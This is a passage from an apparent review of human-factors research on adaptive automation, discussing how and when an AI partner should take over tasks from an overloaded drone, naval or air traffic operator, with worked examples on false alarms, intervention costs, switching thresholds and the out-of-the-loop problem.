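Seven is suspiciously high, because this scenario was part of the data that defined the officer's normal speed. The problem is probably the 3-second margin, which is based on a standard error. A standard error measures how precisely the researchers know the average, so it shrinks as they collect more responses, even if the responses vary as much as before. As such a system collects more data, its threshold moves closer to the average and it classifies more of the ordinary slow responses as overload.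 A margin based on the spread of individual responses would avoid this.

The signals were also too rare and unevenly spaced. None arrived for more than seven minutes in the middle of the scenario, while five arrived within seven seconds near the end. An officer could become overloaded during the gap without giving the system any slow responses to detect. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that the trigger needed more information, so they added the load model.

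In a later experiment, de Greef and Arciszewski studied four warfare officers and four assistants in 20-minute scenarios without adaptive help. Some scenarios involved conventional warfare, while others involved smuggling and had more ships and aircraft that were hard to identify. In the smuggling scenarios, participants responded more slowly and left more tracks waiting for a label, but they did not rate their workload higher.

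De Greef and Arciszewski think the participants kept their workload comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of missing something farther out. One participant said the workload rating should have been at the maximum much of the time, because not all of the work was getting done. A trigger based only on how loaded people feel would have missed this, so the researchers recommend always including a measure of performance.

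Performance was also ambiguous, because the same backlog of unanswered signals can mean overload in one person and sensible priorities in another. Warfare officers left more signals unanswered than assistants did, especially in the harder scenarios. Assistants learn to build a complete picture of the area, while warfare officers learn to concentrate on the difficult cases and leave the easy ones to an assistant, which they didn't have in this experiment. The measured differences between the two groups are less certain than reported, because the analysis appears to treat repeated measurements of the same eight people as independent.

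*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* evaluates the system with eight naval officers and reports that adaptive automation raised efficiency by 60 percent. That is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it does not show that the triggers activated the automation at the right moments, since extra help might have improved efficiency at almost any time in such demanding scenarios.

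### How often a good detector is wrong

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it steps in. Suppose we divide a shift into short windows and the operator is overloaded in 10 percent of them. The detector has a sensitivity of 85 percent, meaning it detects 85 percent of the overloaded windows, and a specificity of 85 percent, meaning it correctly does nothing in 85 percent of the others.

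| | Operator overloaded | Operator not overloaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI steps in | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| AI does nothing | 15 | 765 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 85 of the 220 interventions, or 39 percent, come during real overload. The detector has the same error rate in both columns, but there are nine times as many windows without overload as with it, and each of those can produce a false alarm. With one estimate every 20 seconds, as in Oppelt and colleagues' experiment, the AI partner would step in needlessly about 24 times an hour.

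If a detector's sensitivity and specificity were both 75 percent, close to the accuracy of those researchers' networks, only a quarter of the interventions it triggered would come during overload.

The share of justified interventions also depends on how common overload is. With overload in 30 percent of the windows, 71 percent of the 85-percent detector's interventions would be justified. A designer can therefore use the detector only when overload is already likely, for example when more than ten images are waiting. This is a good reason to combine triggers, since a simple count of images could prevent most of the false alarms from the quiet half hour.

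### What a mistake costs

Whether 39 percent is good enough depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let *N* be the cost of a needless intervention and *M* the cost of a missed one. If the probability of overload is *p*, stepping in is worthwhile when the expected cost of doing nothing is greater than the expected cost of stepping in:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *N*

which is the same as:

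*p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*)

If an unnecessary intervention and a missed one do equal harm, the AI partner should step in only when overload is more likely than not. If a missed intervention does four times as much harm, the AI should step in when the probability of overload is above 20 percent. If it does 20 times as much, the threshold falls to about 5 percent.

The next table shows the effect on an invented detector with three settings. As before, 100 of 1,000 windows are overloaded. The penalty for a needless intervention is 1 point, and the last three columns give the total penalty when a missed intervention adds 1, 4 or 20 points.

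| Setting | Missed | Needless | Total if a miss costs 1 | Total if a miss costs 4 | Total if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in readily | 5 | 270 | 275 | 290 | **370** |
| Middle setting | 15 | 135 | 150 | **195** | 435 |
| Steps in rarely | 40 | 45 | **85** | 205 | 845 |
| Never steps in | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |

Each setting at which the AI steps in is the best choice for one of the three levels of harm. The middle setting is the 85-percent detector described earlier. When both mistakes are equally harmful, it does more harm than having no adaptive automation.

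How readily the AI partner should step in depends on what it does when it intervenes. If it only highlights the most urgent image, a needless intervention takes the operator just a glance, so the threshold can be low. If it takes over a drone's route, the operator may spend half a minute working out where the drone is going, so the threshold should be much higher. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, describe a helicopter system that chooses how to intervene based on the crew's current and predicted tasks and workload.

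In practice, the harm done by a needless intervention varies. Operators who receive many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones, so a setting that makes the AI step in readily could be worse than the table shows.

### Preventing rapid switching

A single threshold can also make the AI partner repeatedly take a task and give it back. Suppose the AI partner takes over the images when the operator is busy more than 80 percent of the time and returns them when that figure falls below 80 percent. The operator is busy 85 percent of the time, and the images account for 30 points of that. When the AI partner takes the images, the operator's load falls to 55 percent, so the AI partner returns them. The load then goes back to 85 percent and the cycle starts again, although the amount of work has not changed.

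The solution is to use separate load levels for stepping in and stepping back. If the AI partner returns the images only when the operator's load is below 45 percent, it will keep them when the load is 55 percent. When it does return them, the load will rise to less than 75 percent, which is too low to make it step in again. In general, the gap between the two levels has to be larger than the load the AI partner takes away.

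*SAHRTA* (2020), a design for a system that adapts to its operator's workload, warns that frequent switching may create a "yo-yo effect" that raises workload, but leaves open how often the system should switch. Rowan's finding that workload stays raised for a while after a switch supports this concern. One response is to consider the effort of switching when deciding whether to switch. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* (Giele, Mioch and colleagues, 2015) presents a model for a person working with a robot that weighs the person's load against the effort of coordinating a new division of work.

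Another safeguard is for the AI to wait until the evidence persists. If the 85-percent detector has to report overload in two windows in a row, the share of justified interventions rises from 39 to 78 percent. However, the detector then misses 28 percent of the overloaded periods instead of 15 percent, and it reacts one window later. These figures assume that the operator is overloaded in both windows 10 percent of the time and in neither the rest of the time, and that the detector's errors in the two windows are independent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, if one operator's pupils are always wide, the second reading will repeat the mistake in the first.

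A recent design for air traffic control uses both safeguards. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can take over routine tasks, such as preparing a transponder code change, but never the task of keeping aircraft apart. In manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In "light" mode, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In "strong" mode, it starts the handoff itself, and the controller has a short time to veto it.

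The assistant rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future. For each of the three, it calculates a weighted score:

score = *w* × current rating + (1 − *w*) × predicted rating

The highest of the three scores determines the mode. If current and predicted ratings count equally, medium traffic now (2) and a forecast of high traffic (3) give a score of 2.5. Suppose the light mode starts at 2.5 and ends at 1.5. If the forecast then drops to medium, the score falls to 2 and the assistant stays in the light mode. A score also has to stay beyond a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes, and this wait is at least as long for stepping back as for stepping in.

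The assistant uses the sensor-based rating of the controller's mental state only when confidence in it is high enough. Without a reliable rating, the assistant cannot enter the strong mode, and it leaves that mode if the rating becomes unreliable. This keeps a faulty sensor from giving the automation more authority. But if a sensor came loose during a rush, the controller would suddenly have to approve each handoff with little time to do so. The paper specifies a design and reports controllers' opinions of it, so it is not evidence that these rules improve performance.

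### Predicting workload a few seconds ahead

If a system can predict overload, the delay in a sensor reading and the wait for a second one matter less. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, tried to do this from recent events alone. Forty-six people kept three, five or seven simulated drones from running out of fuel. They could see a drone's fuel level only by moving the mouse over the drone, and could refuel it only when less than a quarter of its fuel was left. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the shoulder buzzed, and participants pressed a pedal as quickly as they could. A slower response indicated less spare capacity.

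The researchers used the last few seconds of activity to predict each response, and tested their models on people whose data they had not used to build them. Simply recording whether someone had just checked or refueled a drone helped little. Three more detailed measures worked better: the number of checks on drones that were low on fuel, the number of attempts to refuel a drone too early, and an average fuel level that gave extra weight to nearly empty drones. For *K* drones with fuel levels *f*, the weighted average is:

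weighted fuel = (sum of *f*^(1/4) / *K*)^4

Three drones at 50 percent give a weighted fuel level of 50. Drones at 90, 50 and 10 percent have the same ordinary average but a weighted level of 39, because the nearly empty drone counts for more. A typical drop in the weighted level (one standard deviation) slowed responses about as much as adding two drones. Workload can therefore change substantially within seconds while the number of drones stays the same, and a system that only counts drones would miss those changes.

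Boehm and colleagues needed the buzzer only to build the model. A working system could make its predictions from the station's records without attaching anything to the operator, which is a major advantage over measuring EEG or pupil size.

However, the detailed measures did not help predict when people would miss a buzz, which may be a better sign of overload than a slightly slower response. Boehm and colleagues also excluded several people who had missed a large share of the buzzes, some of whom may have been the most overloaded. The detailed measures did predict crashes in the next five seconds better than the simple ones, which Boehm and colleagues interpret as predicting overload. But a drone with almost no fuel is likely to crash soon whatever the operator's workload, so some of that success probably comes from measuring fuel levels. The researchers did not test an AI partner that acted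 on the predictions.

### Predicting whether an intervention will help

Overload matters to the designer mainly because it suggests that help would be useful. A system could instead try to predict the benefit of an intervention directly. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* for the opposite case, in which a robot interrupts its human supervisor to ask for help. The decision is similar because a needless request wastes the supervisor's time and a missed one can leave the robot stuck.

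The usual solution is a fixed rule. In the version used for comparison, the robot sent an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Such a rule detects that the robot has a problem, but not whether a person could solve it or whether the robot would soon recover without help.

Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network on 134 simulated missions. From the robot's recent movements, its map of nearby obstacles and the history of earlier alerts, the network learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much would follow if a person helped. It also learned when to send an alert, using a system of rewards. Each step with progress earned 1 point and each step without it cost 1. An alert that led to help and progress earned:

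1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−*A*))

where *A* is the newly explored area. This is always more than 6 points, however small the progress, so the network could in principle earn rewards by sending alerts just before the robot would have recovered anyway. To check whether help made a real difference, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without it. The robot explored 7.7 square meters more with help, which suggests that the interventions were useful.

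Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while checking the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square meters) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| NASA-TLX workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

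People received fewer alerts, explored more and rated their workload lower with the learned policy than with the fixed rule. Judging from the averages, the policy mostly removed useless alerts, which fell from about nine per session to four, while useful ones fell from about eight to seven. Trust in the robot and the perceived usefulness of the alerts did not differ significantly between the policy and the rule.

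The network may not need to be so complex. In simulation, the researchers tried a simple rule that sent an alert when predicted progress was low without help but not with it. This rule achieved almost 60 percent of the learned policy's gain in explored area over the fixed rule, and a designer could inspect and adjust it much more easily than the network. The outdoor study did not include the simple rule.

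Jiang and colleagues' policy reduced reported workload without estimating it. It did not use heart rate, gaze or a count of the supervisor's other tasks. A policy that also used these measures might do better, for example by delaying an alert while the supervisor was busy with an object.

The method would be harder to apply to the drone station. Jiang and colleagues could measure the result of an intervention within seconds by how much area was explored afterwards. If the AI partner takes over the image queue, the benefit may be that the operator notices a battery warning ten minutes later. No one could tell from the station's records whether the operator would have noticed it anyway.

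## Does stepping in on these estimates improve performance?

A well-timed trigger can still fail to help, because the AI partner may take over the wrong task or the interruption may hurt the operator's performance more than the help improves it. To test the whole loop, researchers compare people who have adaptive automation with people in another condition, and the results depend heavily on which comparison condition they use.

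### Help for operators who miss changes on a map

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested a performance trigger on work much like the drone operator's. Sixteen young adults each supervised a simulated aircraft and ground vehicle on five-minute reconnaissance missions. The aircraft found 20 possible targets, and participants had six seconds to zoom in on each one and label it. The ground vehicle stopped seven times and waited for them to send it on or reroute it. Participants also had to answer messages containing their own call sign.

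Their last task was to watch a map with eight icons that moved at unpredictable times, and to press the space bar whenever they noticed a move. This tested their situation awareness in real time. People often miss changes on a busy display, an effect called change blindness. In a preparatory experiment without automation, participants noticed 35 percent of the moves that occurred while they were labeling targets, and 13 percent of those that occurred while a status bar was flashing elsewhere on the screen.

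Participants worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, they had no help. In the adaptive condition, the computer counted how many of the first four moves they noticed. If they noticed fewer than half, target-recognition software switched on about halfway through the mission and labeled targets until the end. In the static condition, the same software switched on at the same point for everyone, however well they were doing.

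The table shows the results. The workload rating covers the whole mission, and the other rows cover the second half.

| Measure | Manual | Help at a set time | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer own call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

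Participants noticed more changes, answered more awareness questions and call signs correctly, and felt less workload with either kind of help than without it. Adaptive help was also better than help at a set time on every measure in the table except the awareness questions, where the difference was not significant. Handling of the ground vehicle did not differ between the conditions. Parasuraman and colleagues report the advantage of adaptive help in noticing changes as 54 percent in one place and 34 percent in another, but it works out to 35 percent from their own figures.

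How well participants noticed changes was both the trigger for help and the main outcome. The computer used the first four changes to decide whether to help and the researchers used the last four to judge the effect, so the design isn't circular in itself. But the measure that triggers help can improve without the mission going any better. If a drone station's AI partner stepped in whenever replies to headquarters were slow, and its designers judged it by how fast the replies became, it could look successful without anyone finding more boats. The call signs and workload ratings are therefore useful as separate evidence. Participants also had to choose the best route for a platoon at the end of each mission, which is closer to the purpose of reconnaissance, but the researchers did not list that choice among their outcomes.

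### The same help at the same time

The adaptive condition was meant to withhold help from people who did not need it, but it did so in only 4 of its 64 missions. Under high load, every participant fell below the threshold. Under low load, three people did well enough to go without help the first time and one did the second time. In the other 60 missions, the software switched on at the same point and did the same job as in the static condition.

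The four exceptions cannot explain a gap of 15 percentage points. Even if those participants had gone from noticing nothing to noticing everything, they would have raised the average over 64 missions by only 6 points. Excluding these four participants also did not change the statistical results. The advantage of adaptive help also did not depend significantly on load, although under high load everyone received the same help in both conditions.

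Therefore, something other than the trigger probably produced most of the difference. The missions may have differed in a way the paper does not describe, or participants may have guessed which condition they were in. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the differences in workload ratings and response times were highly significant. The experiment is good evidence that target recognition software helps a busy operator, but very weak evidence for switching it on based on the operator's performance.

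The threshold caused the problem. It was set at 50 percent, but people without help noticed about 23 percent of the changes, so nearly everyone set off the trigger, almost regardless of how well they were doing.

Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that adaptive help brought 13 participants up to the level of the three who had done well without it, which they describe as leveling out performance. Some leveling would probably have happened without the help. With only four changes to notice, someone who catches three has often been a little lucky and someone who catches none a little unlucky, so the two groups' scores would tend to move closer together in the second half of the mission.

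### Three claims that need different comparisons

Researchers and designers often merge three claims about adaptive automation:

- Automation helps. To test this, researchers compare the same work with and without it.
- Adaptive automation beats fixed automation. This requires a comparison with help that is always on or comes on at set times.
- Timing the help by measured load is what makes the difference. This requires a comparison with the same amount of the same help at times that have nothing to do with the operator's load.

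An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the drone operator is overloaded for 10 minutes of an hour. If the AI partner takes over the images, it prevents three errors in each overloaded minute and one in each remaining minute. The middle column of the table shows how many errors it prevents in the hour. The last column assumes that the help also makes the operator lose track of the boats, which causes 1.5 new errors for each minute of help.

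| When the AI partner helps | Errors prevented, no drawback | Errors prevented, with drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| 20 minutes chosen at random | 27 | −3 |
| 20 minutes, including all 10 of overload | 40 | 10 |
| The whole hour | 80 | −10 |

In the middle column, researchers who compared well-timed help with no help would credit the adaptive system with preventing 40 errors, although 20 randomly chosen minutes of help would have prevented 27 of them. Leaving the help on for the whole hour would prevent even more errors, without any need to measure the operator. The case for adaptive automation therefore depends on help having a drawback. In the last column it does, and only well-timed help is better than no help.

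### With help and without it

There is good evidence that automation helps when it is right. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people chose the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. Correct software recommendations made their choices faster and more accurate. Incorrect ones sharply reduced accuracy, especially when the software was right 80 percent of the time rather than 60, presumably because people had come to rely on it. Accuracy did not fall this way when the software only listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the judgement to the person.

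Researchers have mostly tested adaptive automation based on brain activity against the same easy comparison, no help. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) studied 12 student air traffic controllers in Toulouse who were finishing three years of training. Each handled two 15-minute scenarios that began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. The system estimated workload from an EEG cap, averaged the estimate over 30 seconds, and compared it with a threshold set for each person. The threshold came from two short practice scenarios, in which the method distinguished easy from hard traffic with an average accuracy of 75 percent.

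In one scenario, the radar display changed whenever the estimate passed the threshold. It hid noncritical alerts and aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, and marked possible collisions with a shrinking box instead of a blinking color. In the other scenario, the display stayed the same.

The display changed more often during the hard minutes than during the easy ones, as intended. Controllers responded faster when it could change (p = 0.045, meaning a difference at least this large would occur in 4.5 percent of such experiments if the changes had no effect). They did not rate their workload significantly lower (p = 0.068), although Aricò and colleagues later cite the ratings as confirming the benefit. The EEG estimate during the hard minutes was lower with the adaptive display, but here too the same estimate was used both to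 trigger the changes and to measure their effect.

The response time measure covers only a small part of a controller's job. It combines the times for seven actions on the screen, such as passing an aircraft to the next sector or closing a menu, and adjusts them for the number of aircraft. It does not count mistakes or near misses, so a controller could get through the menus faster and still overlook a conflict between two aircraft.

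The study also had no condition in which the new display features were always on, though some of them might be worth keeping on permanently. Aricò and colleagues describe the ordinary collision warning as not the most efficient way to catch a controller's attention, and a control room can install a better warning without monitoring controllers' EEG. They argue that permanent help could leave controllers with too little to do. That is possible, but the experiment did not test it, and hiding a few alerts seems unlikely to have that effect.

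### Does the timing matter?

To isolate the effect of timing, a researcher can use a yoked control, in which two people get exactly the same sequence of help but only one person's state determines it. Prinzel (1998) used this design in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* because earlier studies suggested that people perform better and experience less workload when control of a task simply switches more often. A system that switched frequently might therefore get good results even if its readings of the person's state were useless.

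Thirty-six students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while counting high tones among low ones. The computer sometimes took over the joystick task. For 12 students, the timing depended on the EEG engagement index, the ratio of beta waves to alpha and theta waves. Every two seconds, the computer recalculated the index from the previous 20 seconds of brain activity and compared it with the student's resting level. It took over the joystick task when the index was above that level and handed it back when the index was below. Each student in a second group of 12 received the same sequence of handoffs as a partner in the first group. The last 12 received a random sequence with a similar number of handoffs.

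Each student did two 16-minute sessions. In one, the sequence came from the rule just described or was modeled on it. In the other, the rule was reversed, so the computer took the joystick task away from people who were already disengaged.

| Measure | Own brain activity | Partner's sequence | Random sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error, both sessions | 8.55 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| NASA-TLX workload, both sessions | 63.7 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
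| Tone-counting score, normal rule | 94.3 | 87.3 | 85.0 |
| Tone-counting score, reversed rule | 83.3 | 85.3 | 84.3 |

Students whose own brain activity controlled the handoffs made smaller tracking errors and reported much less workload than their partners. The benefit came from the session with the normal rule, in which they did better on all three measures (tracking, workload and tone counting) than any other group in either session. With the reversed rule, the advantage in workload and tone counting disappeared. The partners had the same number of handoffs and the same amount of help, so neither can explain the difference. This is much better evidence that timing matters than the experiments with map changes or air traffic provide.

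The joystick task is still quite different from the drone station. Under the normal rule, control of the joystick switched about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds. A person can take it back immediately because the position of the circle shows everything they need to know. An operator taking back a drone has to work out where it has been, what it was looking for and how much power is left, and could hardly do this four times a minute.

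Besides good timing, the students in the first group had the advantage that the handoffs depended on their own state. They may have learned, perhaps without realizing it, to anticipate or even influence the handoffs, which their partners could not do. Part of the benefit may therefore come from predictability, which a designer could provide more simply with a countdown on the screen.

Wilson and Russell (2007) reported that people supervising simulated uncrewed aircraft performed better when help was triggered by signals from their bodies than when it was given at random. This supports Prinzel's result in work that is closer to the drone operator's.

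A more recent comparison with random timing was less favorable. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) presents a language model that guides pilots through cockpit procedures and adapts its guidance to their brain activity. Pilots were more often at what the researchers classed as optimal workload with adaptive guidance than in the baseline condition. Adaptive guidance did better than randomly changing guidance in procedures where the pilot had to enter data, but worse in some others. Pilots did not complete the nine procedures significantly faster with adaptive guidance than in the other two conditions.

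A disappointing result like this could mean that timing matters little or that the trigger did not track workload. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. A classifier labelled the workload of 14 trainees as they went through five levels of difficulty in a fixed order. Seven trainees got the same label at every level, five of them always "low" and two always "high". Seven of the 14 were labelled "high" at the easiest level, but only five were at the hardest.

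Practice may have made the later levels feel easier, so the labels were not necessarily wrong. But a system that acted on them would have treated half the trainees the same way throughout, making it equivalent to fixed automation for them. Researchers who compare adaptive and fixed systems therefore need to report how often the trigger changed what people received, as Parasuraman and colleagues did.

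Even a yoked control needs careful interpretation when the demands of the work change. In Prinzel's experiment, the joystick task was equally hard throughout, so a partner's sequence of help contained no information about when help would be useful. But two drone operators on the same mission would face the same rush of images at the same time. Help timed to one operator's state would therefore suit the other fairly well, and the two might perform almost equally. This would mean that the right timing depended mostly on the images, not that timing was unimportant. The AI partner could then time its help by counting images, without measuring the operator's brain activity.

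### An average over 35 studies

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. To compare results on different scales, such as seconds and percentages, the analysis uses a measure called Hedges' *g*. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores vary, and applies a small correction because small studies tend to exaggerate the result. For two separate groups with *n* people in total, the formula is:

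*g* = (average with adaptive automation − average without) / standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4*n* − 9))

Suppose operators without adaptive automation label 80 images correctly in an hour, operators with it label 83.5, and the standard deviation is 10. The difference divided by the standard deviation is 0.35. With 24 operators, the correction for small samples reduces this to 0.34.

The last column of the table converts each *g* into the chance that a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation would have a better result than a randomly chosen person without it, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If the automation made no difference, the chance would be 50 percent.

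| Outcome | *g* (approximate) | 95% confidence interval | Chance of a better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 60% |
| Safety and awareness | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 58% |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 64% |

Johnson calls the effect on workload large, but by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.2 is small. The estimates are also rougher than they look in the table. All three intervals are exactly 0.50 wide, although an interval's width depends on how many studies there are, how big they are and how much their results vary. A study needed to report only one kind of outcome to qualify, so the three intervals presumably draw on different sets of studies and would be unlikely to have the same width.

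Johnson does not list the 35 studies or give figures for how much their results varied, which makes the analysis hard to check. Two of the studies cited for the effect on workload are missing from the references.

A bigger problem for a designer is that the analysis combines comparisons with manual work and with fixed automation. If half the studies compared adaptive automation with manual work and found an effect of 0.7, and the other half compared it with fixed automation and found no effect, the average would still be about 0.35. Johnson also included systems in which the user decides when to switch. The averages therefore support the claim that some form of flexible automation beats whatever alternatives researchers chose. They cannot show whether it beats fixed automation, and they provide even less evidence about timing.

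Johnson found that triggers based on the operator's state produced the strongest gains, followed by event triggers, and that performance triggers had the smallest and least consistent effects. If this ranking holds up, it would bear on when to step in. However, Johnson gives no numbers for it. Studies that use physiological sensors may also differ from the others in their tasks, their participants and what they compare the automation with, and any of these could affect the order.

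Many of the studies used laboratory simulations, where researchers could seldom measure safety directly, so the safety figure comes from substitutes such as awareness scores and responses to automation failures. Awareness scores predict performance only weakly, so a modest improvement in them is little evidence that a real control room would have fewer accidents.

### When it makes no difference or does harm

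In about half of Johnson's studies, people worked faster or more accurately with adaptive support. In others, it made little difference, especially when workload was low. In a 2012 experiment, Jürgen Sauer and colleagues found "no clear benefits" for any one kind of automation on the main task in a low-stress setting. Johnson suggests that null results typically occurred where the ordinary automation already worked well or the adaptive rules were badly tuned. Both explanations are plausible, but the second could excuse almost any failure.

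In some experiments, help triggered by poor performance increased workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with help triggered by events or chosen by the operator. Johnson thinks operators may worry about losing control whenever they falter. A drone operator who mislabels two boats and immediately loses control of the image queue might well take it as a reprimand, and spend the next few minutes thinking about that instead of the search.

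Assistance can also be tiring at first because people have to learn how it behaves. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) studied people who used both hands to control a robot remotely. In the first task, the group whose assistance adapted to their emotional state reported fewer negative feelings than a group whose assistance did not. But both assisted groups reported more physical fatigue during that task, which the researchers attribute to the effort of adapting to a machine that intervenes. These results are ratings, so they do not show whether anyone controlled the robot better.

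Only two of the 35 studies checked people's skills by having them do the task by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference between people who had used adaptive and fixed automation. The other suggested that manual performance had declined slightly after adaptive automation because the machine had been doing the critical parts.

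## Does relieving the operator cost them awareness?

The out-of-the-loop problem is that an operator can do well while the AI partner handles a task correctly, yet be unable to take the task back when something goes wrong. If relieving the operator causes this problem, an AI partner that lowers their workload during a rush may leave them less able to cope ten minutes later.

### How an operator loses track

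Suppose the AI partner takes over steering drones two, three and four for 20 minutes so the operator can clear the backlog of images. The operator now checks those drones less often, say every eight minutes instead of every two. When checks are evenly spaced, the operator's information is on average half an interval old, so its average age rises from one minute to four.

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, review several studies in which operators looked less at the raw information once automation was handling it. They also describe a 1993 flight simulation experiment by Raja Parasuraman and others. People without pilot training noticed more than 70 percent of engine problems when they did the engine task by hand. When automation took over that task and they had to steer and manage fuel themselves, they noticed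 far fewer of the automation's failures. The decline disappeared when watching the automation was their only job. This is a problem for adaptive automation, which takes work away so that the operator can do something else. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) similarly reports that drivers who use the automation to do other things are less aware than people driving manually.

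The operator also loses the feedback that comes from acting. Someone steering drone four chooses a heading, sees the drone drift and corrects for the wind, and so learns that there is a headwind. When the AI partner steers, the same information may be on the screen, but the operator doesn't need to use it. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers who only monitored traffic were slower to answer questions about it, and remembered less of it as traffic increased.

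If the operator has little else to do, their mind may wander to things unrelated to the work. Estimates of how much time people spend this way range from 24 to 60 percent. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler asked pilots what they were thinking about while they flew approaches in a simulator. When automation was higher and they had nothing to do, the pilots thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight. Their spare capacity was supposed to go to that planning and improve their projection of the situation.

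Finally, the operator learns that checking is rarely worthwhile, because after months in which the AI partner has steered every drone correctly, another check will almost certainly find nothing. Looking less often at a reliable system is partly a sensible use of time, but it can turn into complacency. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency frees attention for mind wandering, but acknowledge that mind wandering could instead lead to complacency.

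A later experiment casts some doubt on that link. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) had 16 people supervise an obstacle-avoiding autopilot for 45 minutes at each of two levels of reliability. Their minds wandered about as often at both levels. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it gives designers little reason to expect that occasional errors will keep an operator's mind on the work.

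### Better routine work, worse recovery

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a given step or takes over later steps, such as choosing an action as well as analyzing information. The researchers expected more automation to improve routine work but make failures worse. They named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

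The original papers seldom reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Ignoring ties, the formula is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For example, three degrees of automation form three pairs. If awareness is lower with more automation in two pairs and higher in one, tau is (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33. The table shows the averages. The p-values are one-sided, meaning the researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they expected.

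| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Main task by hand after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The averages match the predicted trade-off, but only the improvement in routine work is well established. Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Reported workload fell in six, did not change in four and rose in two, so a designer cannot assume that more automation will reduce the workload operators report. Tau measures how consistently an outcome changes, not by how much, so an experiment in which awareness fell slightly but significantly at every step would score −1.

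Another weakness of the awareness result is that Onnasch and colleagues counted some errors, such as following incorrect advice from the automation, as evidence of poor awareness. This is close to the circular reasoning that critics of situation awareness object to.

Their most useful finding for a designer comes from six experiments comparing automation that analyzed information with automation that also chose actions. Across these, tau was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for manual work after a failure. On this evidence, an AI partner that sorts images is safer than one that decides which boat to follow, because the operator must still understand the situation to make the decision. However, the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, both by some of the researchers who carried out the meta-analysis.

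More recent work supports the general pattern. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had people do a simulated air traffic control task with either a lower or a higher degree of automation. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, people with the lower degree resolved it faster.

### Do experts pay the same price?

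Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the prediction on licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. Awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear. Elsewhere, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers cannot extrapolate from laboratory tasks to a control room.

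Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The wrong thing failed. The automation guided crews through test procedures, but the failure was a valve in the plant. The automation itself kept working.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings were. A crew could know that a valve's position mattered without knowing whether it was open.
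- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.
- With eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The researchers did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance after a failure.
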